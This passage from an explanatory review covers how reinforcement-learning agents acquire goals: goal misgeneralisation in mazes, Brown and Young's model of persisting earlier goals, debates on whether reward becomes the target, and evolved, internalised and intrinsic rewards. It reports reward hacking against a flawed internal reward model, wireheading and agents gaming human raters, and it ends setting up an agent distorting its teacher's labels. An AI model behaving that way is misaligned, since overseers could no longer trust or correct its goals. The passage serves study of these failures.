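Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze, where the goal was a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward function had never distinguished "yellow" from "line", so neither choice was a mistake under the rule used to train the agent.

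Agents can also come to treat a means as an end even when the means itself earns no reward. In a maze with keys and chests, opening a chest used up a key and gave a reward, while collecting a key gave none. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

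It isn't always clear which part of an agent represents its values. These agents used PPO, which trains an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stayed there or come back. In all 114 cases, the agent passed through the wall and kept going right. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic valued the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

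### Crosses, rings and diamonds

These experiments show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an agent's goals depend on its training history, including earlier training on goals it no longer needs.

Each attempt takes place in a new 8×8 maze, which the agent receives as a small colour image. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the attempt. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the attempt ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The objects come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The goal is one combination of colour and shape, such as a red cross, and stays the same for an entire stage of training, which lasts 3 million steps of PPO. The agent is a convolutional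 neural network, a standard design for processing images, with 4.8 million weights that start at random values.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They left out blue goals in the second stage because the images encode red and blue in equivalent ways. They added 190 agents, for a total of 298, for experiments with distractors, which are objects that appear in the maze but don't affect the reward.

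The researchers tested each agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first, or whether it reached neither in 200 steps. Some objects had a colour (green) or a shape (a circle or a hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal. There were 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs, and each agent faced every pair 100 times. For an agent trained on one goal, 253 of these pairs didn't include that goal, so it had never been rewarded for reaching either object.

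It was possible that agents would choose erratically in these mazes. Brown and Young checked by giving each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If V(A) and V(B) are the scores of two objects, the probability that the agent chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. "Neither object" also gets a score, fixed at 0, so a negative score means the agent would more often reach nothing than reach that object.

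Scores like these work only if an agent's choices are consistent with each other. If an agent chooses crosses over rings with odds of 3 to 1 and rings over diamonds with odds of 2 to 1, the Elo formula implies that it chooses crosses over diamonds with odds of 6 to 1. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings.

Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, calculated scores from three of the groups and used them to predict choices in the fourth. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding those where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with each other. It doesn't show that the choices could have been predicted from the agent's training, which is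 a harder problem.

### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature, such as being red or being a cross, by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Shape usually counted for more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about convolutional networks. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions to this preference for shape, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and cared only weakly about diamonds.

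Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also come to prefer crosses. To check that this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose first goal had a certain feature with agents trained identically except that a different feature replaced it. The first group valued the feature much more.

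One reason may be that the second stage doesn't penalize the old values. If every maze contains a red cross and no other object, an agent loses no reward by also valuing blue diamonds. The corridor agent's outdated value for cell 3 lasted for a similar reason.

Existing values also limited how strongly agents learned new ones. Brown and Young trained an agent on one red object and then on a red cross. It came to value red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent's liking for red was already enough to lead it to the new goal. Consistent with this, performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it didn't drop at all because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing. Brown and Young compare this effect to blocking in animal learning, where an animal that has learned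 that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later comes on with the tone.

The order of training mattered when two goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross was in the second goal instead of the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Predicting values from a training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten hidden numbers, or latent variables, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. In the simplest version, each of the four colours and six shapes has one number, and an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its colour and shape.

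The model converts values into choice probabilities with the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In an invented example, suppose "cross" is worth 1.5 to an agent, "red" is worth 0.5, and "black" and "ring" are worth nothing. A black cross then has a value of 1.5 and a red ring has a value of 0.5, so the agent chooses the black cross over the red ring with probability σ(1.5 − 0.5) = σ(1) = 0.73. The full model also allows a third outcome, reaching neither object, which has a value of 0. With that included, the agent reaches the black cross with probability 0.63, the red ring with probability 0.23, and neither with probability 0.14.

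The next step is to work out where these values come from. For each stage of training, the model adjusts its numbers by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly changing them in the direction that most increases a chosen quantity. For a stage without a distractor, that quantity is

J = p + τh(p),

where p = σ(v) is the probability that an agent reaches a goal of value v instead of reaching nothing. The function h(p) is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest at p = 0.5, and τ sets how much it counts. Without the entropy term, the goal's value would keep rising forever. With it, the slope of J with respect to v is

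(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)),

which reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so that is where the goal's value settles. A second stage starts from the numbers that the first stage left, and it only has to make up the difference between the new goal's current value and 1/τ.

To continue the invented example, suppose τ = 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value is 2. All values start at 0, and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on a blue cross makes "blue" and "cross" worth 1 each. A red cross then starts with a value of 1 because of its shape. Training on it adds another 1, split equally between "red" and "cross". The agent ends with "cross" at 1.5 and "red" at 0.5, the values used above.

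| Invented training history | Blue | Red | Cross | Chance of choosing a black cross over a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.62 |

The first two agents finish training on the same goal and give it the same total value, but they would behave differently in a maze with a black cross and a red ring. In the second row, "blue" has kept its value from the first stage, the repeated feature "cross" has become stronger, and "red" has reached only half the value it has in the first row. If the two goals had no feature in common, each stage would add 1 to both of its features and the order of the stages would make no difference.

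Real networks learn some features faster than others, and training on one can affect the value of another. The full model represents this with a 10×10 matrix, S. If φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks an object's features and w is the list of latent variables, the object's value is v = φ·Sw. When training on a goal ends, the new list is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − v₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where w₀ is the list at the start of the stage and v₀ is the goal's value at that point. The top of the fraction is the shortfall that training has to make up, as in the example. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the features, giving more to those the network learns easily. If there is a distractor in the maze, gradient ascent also pushes down the value of the distractor's features, by more if the agent is more likely to choose it. Something similar may explain why a few levels with misplaced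 coins helped so much in CoinRun, since in those levels running to the end would sometimes have missed the reward.

Brown and Young set the entries below the diagonal of S to zero, which leaves 55 to fit. They also fitted τ and a starting value for w, for a total of 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. They simulated each agent's training, compared the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjusted the 57 numbers to reduce the error.

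The fitted value of τ was 0.698, so the simulated agents stop learning when their goal has a value of about 1.43, at which point they reach it about 81% of the time. The fit also gives each feature a strength, which governs how quickly agents learn to value it. The strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. Some effects between features are negative, so training an agent on crosses makes rings less attractive to it. With the fitted values in the formulas above, an agent trained only on a red cross should choose a black cross over a red ring about 89% of the time.

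These strengths may help explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour. Red and blue are weaker than crosses but stronger than diamonds, so whether shape beats colour depends on the particular shape and colour. Their thin yellow line may have been a weak shape, but this is a guess, and the two studies used different mazes and images.

### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young measured the error as a KL divergence, where lower is better and 0 means the predicted probabilities exactly match the observed ones. They compared their model with simpler versions of it and with a predictor that gave every outcome an equal chance.

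| Predictor | Fitted to all agents | Tested on held-out training histories | Fitted to one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Ignores effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

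The error barely rises on held-out training histories, so the model generalises beyond the agents it was fitted to. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, it did about as well on agents trained with them. Even when they fitted a separate score to every object for every agent, using the agents' actual choices, the error was 0.092. On held-out histories, the full model therefore gets 78% of the way from guessing to the best that scores of this kind can do, without using any choices by the agents it predicts.

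The model that used only the last stage did much worse than the full model, which is the clearest evidence that earlier goals matter. The evidence that their order matters is weaker. Ignoring order hardly increased the error, and Brown and Young concede that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture it.

The full model also correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of pairs. This fell to 79.03% after Brown and Young rescaled the results to exclude attempts that reached neither object. Rescaling can't change which object the model ranks higher, so the drop presumably comes from pairs that no longer count as near-ties. These would be pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object but favoured one when it did. Both figures come from the fit to all 298 agents, so they don't show how well the model predicts the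 preferences of new ones.

The study is also limited to one network design, one learning algorithm, one type of maze and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, although many histories were similar enough to serve as rough repeats. The preference for shape probably reflects the network design, and longer training might weaken the influence of early goals. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects with one colour and one shape, but would fail for an agent that sought red crosses and avoided all other red objects and crosses.

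### Can reward itself become the goal?

The agents in these mazes learned to pursue things that had accompanied reward, such as a shape or a corner. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that we should expect this, and that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily for its own sake.

Turner argues that in a method like PPO, the reward is a number that the training code uses to adjust the network's weights, and the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. Suppose a robot sees some trash, puts it in a bin and gets a reward. The adjustment strengthens whatever processing led to that action, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. It could strengthen a desire for reward only if the robot were already acting on thoughts about reward. Turner concludes that the reward function shapes an agent's habits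 and shouldn't be read as a statement of the agent's goals.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the maze, selecting agents that get reward also selects agents that go to red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people's goals are things like food and friendship.

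This answer is weaker if the reward differs slightly from the task almost everywhere. An agent trained on human ratings might nearly always do a little better by working out what the rater wants to see, and training would then keep favouring agents that attend to the rating. It is also weaker if the agent knows about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that language models do, because they have already read about reward.

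His essay concentrates on agents that learn to respond to situations without planning ahead. Steven Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* instead considers agents that plan with a learned critic. Such an agent predicts where a plan would lead and uses its critic, not the reward function, to judge the outcome. The reward function plays no part until the agent has acted, and then it corrects the critic through temporal-difference updates. The corridor agent likewise chose by its old values when it walked to cell 4 after the reward had moved.

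Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person decides based on learned values, which count against taking it. Some people with addictions go further and take medication that blocks the drug's rewarding effects, which Byrnes compares to an agent editing its own reward function to match its values. In that case, correcting the critic afterwards would be too late, because the agent has already changed the reward function that would correct it.

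Agents with critics may still come to pursue reward. Byrnes also warns that continued training can make an agent's motivations fit the reward function too well, including its errors. At the extreme, the agent may take control of the reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. On this view, how closely an agent's goals match its reward depends partly on when training stops and which situations the agent has avoided.

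Some planners plainly optimise the reward that their rule assigns. The forum post *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free* cites AlphaZero, a program that plays Go by searching through possible continuations. At the end of a simulated game, a hardwired rule gives a reward for a win or a loss, and the post argues that the program optimises this reward, however its designers trained its other parts. Armstrong's block-pushing robot is an even simpler case, because it calculated the value of its actions directly from the reward function.

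Byrnes's point still applies to part of what AlphaZero does. Early in a game of Go, the search usually stops long before the end of the game, so a learned network has to evaluate the positions it reaches. Near the end, the search reaches finished games, which the fixed rule can score. Both descriptions can therefore be right about the same program at different stages, and much of this dispute is about how far an agent's decisions depend on a fixed rule and how far on learned estimates.

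Brown and Young's agents are the kind Turner had in mind, since they were trained with PPO and did no explicit planning. Their lasting attachment to features of old goals is good evidence that the current reward function doesn't fully determine what an agent pursues. It is much weaker evidence that agents don't pursue reward. An agent might go to a black cross because it values crosses or expects them to bring reward, and it would make the same moves either way.

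Turner's essay describes a choice that would distinguish these agents, between completing the task without getting the reward and getting the reward without completing the task. The agents never faced this choice in the mazes. They saw only a picture of the board, and in training they could earn a reward only by reaching the goal object.

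## How can an agent acquire labels its designers did not write?

In the mazes, people had written every reward, and the agents differed only in what they learned to pursue. Designers can also let agents acquire labels that no person wrote. Agents can inherit labels, with selection over many lifetimes keeping the ones that work. A single agent can also form labels during its own life, using a teacher's feedback, the behaviour of others or its own observations.

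### Organisms that inherit their standards

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. Each organism in their simulated world inherits one neural network that chooses its actions and another that rates how good its current situation is. The organism becomes more likely to repeat actions that raise the rating and less likely to repeat actions that lower it. This learning changes the action network throughout life, but the evaluation network stays as it was at birth, and new versions arise only when organisms reproduce.

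No one labels food as good for the organisms. An organism whose evaluation network happens to rate food highly will learn to find it, which makes the organism more likely to survive and pass that network on. Because the network rates situations, it resembles a value function more than a reward function. The corridor agent had to learn that cell 2 is better than cell 1, but such an organism could be born with that ranking.

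Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. Selection pushes the ratings towards survival, whereas an organism that learns without it may become very good at seeking out situations that kill it. Learning lets organisms acquire behaviour they weren't born with. When Ackley and Littman ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, it did well at first but eventually died out, so survival to a deadline doesn't show that inherited labels will keep working.

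Whether a label is good also depends on what an organism can already do. A taste for nuts is no use to an animal that can't crack them. Batali and Grundy (1996) therefore argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an innate system for evaluating actions must evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

*Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reimplemented Ackley and Littman's world, ran 4,000 trials, and added survival statistics that the original lacked. It also tested agents that chose actions with a list of rules instead of a neural network. These agents survived an average of 74 steps longer with learning alone than neural-network agents did with both learning and evolution. Survival in this world therefore depends heavily on the form of the policy, so it is a poor measure of how good the inherited labels are.

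### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the evolutionary idea into a definition. It starts with an agent A, a set of reward functions that A could use, a range of environments, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to an agent's whole life. For each reward function r, a new agent learns in an environment drawn at random, and its life there produces a history, h. The optimal reward function is

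r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over environments and over chance events in the agent's life. The agent learns only from r and never sees F.

The search can therefore learn what is true across all the environments, such as that food is good, while the agent's value function learns what is true only in its own environment, such as which corner the food is in.

Singh and colleagues tried this in Hungry-Thirsty, the gridworld where an agent gains fitness on every step that it isn't hungry but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and lived for 75,000 steps.

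| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Many of the reward functions produced fitter agents than any based only on fitness events. Reward functions that gave a positive number for being fed and 0 for everything else did very poorly.

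In the last two rows, the agent earns more for being fed if it is also thirsty. This looks odd but hardly matters, because the agent can't control whether thirst returns just as it eats. That happens a tenth of the time, so a meal is worth about 0.55 on average.

The difference between the first two rows matters much more. Drinking gains no fitness, but the best reward includes a small penalty for thirst, so drinking immediately improves the agent's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step. With a reward based only on fitness, drinking becomes attractive much later, after value has spread back to it from a meal, as value spread along the corridor from cell 4.

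The negative rewards probably help too. The agents start with estimates close to 0 for every action, so an action that brings a small penalty soon looks worse than one the agent hasn't tried. This keeps a hungry agent exploring. If hunger earns 0, all actions look about equally good until the agent happens to eat. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why the simplest rewards did so badly.

Both advantages come from the agent's limits. With unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it has, so a reward that copied the fitness function would be hard to beat. In a life of 75,000 steps, a reward the agent can learn from quickly may be better than one that matches the fitness function exactly. The definition also makes the best reward depend on the agent, which fits Booth and colleagues' later finding that rewards suited to one learner often don't suit another.

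The extra reward for quenched thirst rewards a means to an end, which Marklund and colleagues showed can be disastrous, but here the search found a safe size for it. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well, and 0.04 worked best. With some of the other penalties, agents spent much less time thirsty but had lower fitness, because quenched thirst was so rewarding that they neglected food. Under the best reward function, an agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 per step, whereas Participant 25 in Booth and colleagues' study assigned a reward of 0.3 to the same condition.

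In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues use results like these to question the usual division between extrinsic rewards, such as food, and intrinsic ones, such as the pleasure of exploring. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. On the evolutionary view, animals evolved both kinds of reward because both helped them reproduce. The two kinds differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to reproductive success, which is a matter of degree. In Hungry-Thirsty, food contributes to fitness directly and water one step less directly.

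Trying every candidate works only when there are few of them. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched a much larger space of reward functions with genetic programming, which evolves small programs. In early results, evolved programs that could read the agent's hunger and thirst did better than the best of the 3,240 rewards, and programs that could also read its position did slightly better still. Adding irrelevant random inputs slowed the search relatively little.

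Niekum contrasts evolved rewards with the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced. That shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial values, so the agent can eventually unlearn its effects. An evolved reward defines a new problem that is easier to learn and has a closely related solution. This is more powerful but less safe, because the two solutions may differ in environments that the search didn't include.

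### Labels from births and deaths

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) selects agents through simulated births and deaths, without a program that scores them and picks the best. Agents move around a flat, continuous world and gain energy by eating. They lose a little energy on every step, and more if they push themselves forward hard. An agent with more energy is more likely to have a child and less likely to die, though the risk of death also rises with age.

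Each agent's reward on a step is

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|,

where n is the number of foods it has just eaten and |a| is the strength of its movement. The weights w_food and w_act are the agent's labels. A child inherits them with small random changes and keeps them for life. It doesn't inherit any behaviour, because its policy network starts with random weights and has to learn through PPO.

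The initial weights were close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, with five runs in each environment. They compared the results with weights that had mutated without selection, to rule out random drift.

| Environment | Reward for normal food | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Positive, mostly above 4 | Movement: strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
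| Smaller world, so food is denser | Slightly positive, rarely large | Movement: no clear tendency |
| Food clustered in the centre | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Food cluster that moves around | Much as in the baseline | Movement: mostly negative in all five runs |
| Some food has little energy | Strongly positive | Poor food: anywhere from negative to positive |
| Some food is poisonous | Strongly positive | Poison: positive in most runs |

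Kanagawa and Doya expected agents to evolve a dislike of effort, since movement uses energy. They suggest that a reward for movement may have helped newborns, which have to explore before they have found any food, even though it could make experienced adults waste energy. Because each agent's labels stay the same for life, the same setting had to serve both ages.

Evolved labels can be wrong, as the result for poison shows most clearly. Eating poison costs energy, yet in most runs the agents evolved to find it rewarding, though less so than normal food. The world held up to 120 normal foods and only 40 poisonous ones, so an agent that ate everything it came across would still gain energy. That may have left little pressure to correct the label. Selection acts on an agent's whole life, so an agent with one bad label can do well if its other labels are good. This fits the results in the smaller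 world, where food was easy to find and even the label for food hardly evolved.

Kanagawa and Doya wrote no fitness function for these agents, but they still made many of the choices that determined the result. They set the rules for birth and death, and they tuned how much energy the agents used so that the population would survive. When movement used twice as much energy, the population went extinct in all ten test runs. The researchers also let only food and movement carry a reward, so no agent could have evolved a liking for company, for example, even if that would have been useful.

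### Cues that become rewarding

Evolution is too slow to label everything an animal will meet in its life. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews how animals and people acquire new rewards through learning. In a standard experiment on what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement, rats repeatedly see a visual cue followed by food. When they then get a lever that produces the cue but no food, they press it repeatedly.

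The rats might press the lever only because they still expect food. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005 with sugar water. After the rats had learned to associate the sugar water with the cue, the researchers gave it to them with lithium chloride, which causes sickness and makes the sugar water unappealing. The rats kept working for the cue. Rigoli concludes that they had come to value the cue for itself, so learning had added a new reward to their reward function.

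But a TD learner with an ordinary value function could do the same. Like the corridor agent after its reward moved, it would keep its old value for the cue until it experienced the cue again and what followed. In the meantime, that value could reinforce lever pressing. The experiment is good evidence that the rats weren't planning ahead to the food, but it doesn't show whether the cue had become a new reward or just had an outdated value estimate.

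A better test is to keep presenting the cue without food. Its appeal should fade if it is only a forecast of food, but not if it is a true reward. Secondary rewards do fade, but Singh and colleagues point out that the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without further pairing. By this test, most secondary rewards look more like forecasts.

### A caregiver who leaves

People often keep doing what their parents approved of long after their parents have stopped watching. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied how a reinforcement-learning agent could do the same. The agent lives on a 5×5 grid with one green square and three blocks in random positions. It can turn 90 degrees or move forward one square, and each forward move reduces its reward by 0.045. If it reaches the green square, it starts again on a new random grid. An episode lasts 20 steps.

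For the first 6,000 episodes, a simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square. Then the caregiver leaves. An ordinary PPO agent learns to reach the square while the caregiver is present, but its performance quickly drops to zero afterwards.

The agent has adapted correctly to its new rewards, although this may look like forgetting. Ignoring discounting, reaching a green square four moves straight ahead was worth 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22 when the caregiver was there. It is now worth −0.18, while turning on the spot has no penalty.

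Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's solution is an internal reward model. This is a neural network that takes in the state and the agent's action and predicts the caregiver's reward. The agent records the rewards it gets from the caregiver and trains the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Most steps earn nothing from the caregiver, so the training data is balanced to include enough of the rarer positive rewards. The total reward the agent learns from is

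U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i.

R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. R_s is the caregiver's reward, and R_i is the internal model's prediction of that reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the agent switches from her rewards to its own predictions when she leaves.

Averaged over ten runs, agents with this model kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. Unlike a conditioned reinforcer, the internal reward didn't fade, because the agent no longer received data from the caregiver to update the model. Any mistakes in the model would persist for the same reason.

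The internal model also helped agents adapt to harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with a caregiver and one block, then gave them another 6,000 episodes with five blocks and no caregiver. Agents with the internal model did significantly better than agents that stopped learning after the one-block stage. They did not differ significantly from agents that continued to receive the caregiver's true rewards on the harder grids, though ten runs might not be enough to detect a modest gap.

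The reward model may transfer more easily than the policy because its task is simpler. The policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right to navigate a new grid, while the reward model only has to recognise the move that enters the green square, which looks similar however many blocks there are. A good reward model can therefore train the policy in places where the caregiver has never been.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also tried a task in which one agent had to help another by moving a boulder out of its path. The caregiver rewarded the first agent when the second reached its goal, then left after 2,400 episodes. An ordinary agent stopped moving the boulder after she left, while one with an internal reward model continued to help on new grids.

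The caregiver in this task rewarded the final outcome. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human caregiver might more naturally reward the helper as soon as it moved the boulder, and that their agent would then learn that moving boulders was the goal. The agent cannot tell whether the caregiver approves of an action for its own sake or for what it leads to.

### What happens when the internal model is wrong?

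Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal model on one twelfth of the data to see what happens when an agent hasn't fully learned its caregiver's values. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward went up while the number of goals it reached went down. The agent was reward hacking, with its own model as the flawed proxy. It had learned to move in loops that the model rewarded, without ever entering the green square.

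In tests, each doubling of the number of observed rewards reduced the model's error by about a factor of ten. If that holds across the whole range, cutting the data to a twelfth would make the error several thousand times larger.

Small errors can be harmful because they add up over many steps. Suppose a model correctly predicts 0.4 for reaching the green square but predicts 0.05 instead of 0 for turning on the spot. An agent could then earn 1.0 by spinning for an entire episode, more than the 0.8 the caregiver would have given it for reaching the goal twice. The bonus for entering cell 3 of the corridor had the same effect.

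The agent was improving by the measure of its internal reward, so that reward couldn't have revealed this problem. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner could see the decline only because they knew the caregiver's criterion and could count how often the agent met it. The agent also had no opportunity to deliberately influence what its caregiver taught it, which could cause other errors.

More time with a caregiver makes the model more accurate, but it takes up her time and delays the agent's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent is ready for independence when one more reward from the caregiver would improve the model too little to justify the extra time and delay. An agent can't easily judge this, because the value of an accurate model depends on situations it hasn't met yet. They suggest that cultural evolution could provide an estimate instead, so part of the decision would depend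 on selection over many lifetimes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same approach on a larger scale, training a reward model on people's ratings and then using that model to train a language model.

### Copying an expert's choices

Some learners have no teacher but can watch someone more experienced. Rigoli describes imitative incentive learning, in which an individual comes to want what it sees another seek. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) asked how much an agent could learn from an expert's actions without trying to work out the expert's goals.

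Keßler and colleagues had agents explore 10×10 gridworlds with walls and four special squares, which had average rewards of 0, 25, 50 and 75. For the first ten episodes, each social learner could see an expert that had already trained for 120 episodes in the same world. The learner then had ten episodes alone. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of each experiment.

They tested two ways of using what the expert did. In value shaping, the learner adds a bonus, κ, to its own value for any action it sees the expert take:

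Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ.

In decision biasing, the learner keeps its values as they are but is more likely to choose moves that bring it closer to the expert. Some learners of each type also built a map of which squares led where and used it to simulate moves for practice.

Learners that used value shaping performed as well as the expert while it was there, with or without a map, and remained steady after it left. Learners that used decision biasing without a map did worse after the expert left than agents that had always learned alone, because they had reliable values only along the routes the expert had taken. Those that used decision biasing with a map kept improving and eventually did better than the learners that used value shaping.

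In another experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards when the expert left. At first, every type of agent performed worse except the solitary learners without maps. Value shaping had boosted actions that might now lead to the wrong square. Agents with maps recovered, and all the social learners ended up with more accurate values than the solitary learners.

They could recover because the bonus changes only the learner's values, while the world still determines the rewards. If α = 0.5 and the agent's other values are right, each time the agent tries an action again, it removes half of any undeserved bonus that remains. The internal reward model, by contrast, supplies the reward itself, so no outside reward can correct it after the caregiver leaves. Value shaping by the expert therefore gives the learner a learned ranking of actions, which is easier to correct than a new label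 for success.

### Rewards from the agent's own observations

An agent can also generate its own rewards without a caregiver or expert. Belikov's research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) defines an intrinsic reward as one that an agent computes only from what it observes during its life. The designers write a general formula that they hope will lead to useful behaviour in many environments. What the formula rewards depends on the agent's experience.

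One option is to reward the agent for prediction errors. This encourages it to explore what it can't yet predict and to move on once it can. But the agent can get stuck watching a source of random noise, because it never learns to predict the noise and so keeps getting rewarded.

Another option is empowerment, which rewards an agent for being in states where its actions have many predictable effects. If A is the agent's action and S′ is the next state, the reward is based on

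I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is high if many states could come next. The second is high if the next state remains uncertain even when the action is known. Empowerment is the largest value of this difference that the agent could achieve from state s by varying how it chooses its actions.

In the middle of an open gridworld, an agent can move to four squares. If it chooses at random, the first term is 2 bits and the second is 0, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so only three outcomes are possible and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Random noise gives the agent no empowerment because it increases both terms equally.

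Empowerment has a different weakness. An agent may become fixated on an object that it can put into many states, such as a switch with a lot of settings. If the agent could choose any of 16 settings in a single action, it would have 4 bits of empowerment at the switch, twice as much as in the middle of the grid, so it would have no reason to leave.

Belikov gives further examples of behaviour that earns a high reward but achieves nothing. An agent could fill a notebook with random symbols and earn reward because the notebook holds a lasting record of what it chose to write. Two agents could send each other random messages and give predictable replies, which would give each a lot of control over what it observed next. Belikov thinks all rewards based on information have this sort of problem and that changing the agent alone probably won't solve it.

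The agenda instead proposes changing the environment. If every action used energy, and low energy made an agent's movements unreliable, an agent that spent too long at the switch would lose control and therefore empowerment. It would have a reason to leave and recharge. Other agents could also interrupt it or compete for the switch, although adding them might not help if they behaved predictably or each kept to its own toy.

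Belikov outlines an experiment to test whether limited energy prevents these failures, so the remedy is still a proposal. Even if it works, an agent that alternates between the switch and the charger would earn a high reward and never run out of energy, yet might do nothing its designers wanted.

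## Can an agent that learns its labels distort them?

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's undertrained reward model was wrong by accident, because their agent could not influence what its caregiver taught it. In other designs, the agent learns its labels while it is also trying to earn reward, so its actions affect the evidence it learns from. It can then sometimes earn more reward by steering that evidence towards labels that are easy to satisfy.

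### Two teachers

In an invented example, an agent's designers want it to collect either gems or shells, and it has time to collect only one kind. Under the gem rule, it earns 10 for collecting gems and nothing for shells. Under the shell rule, it earns 4 for collecting shells and nothing for gems. The two rules are equally likely to be right. An honest teacher would tell the agent which one is, so the agent's expected reward would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

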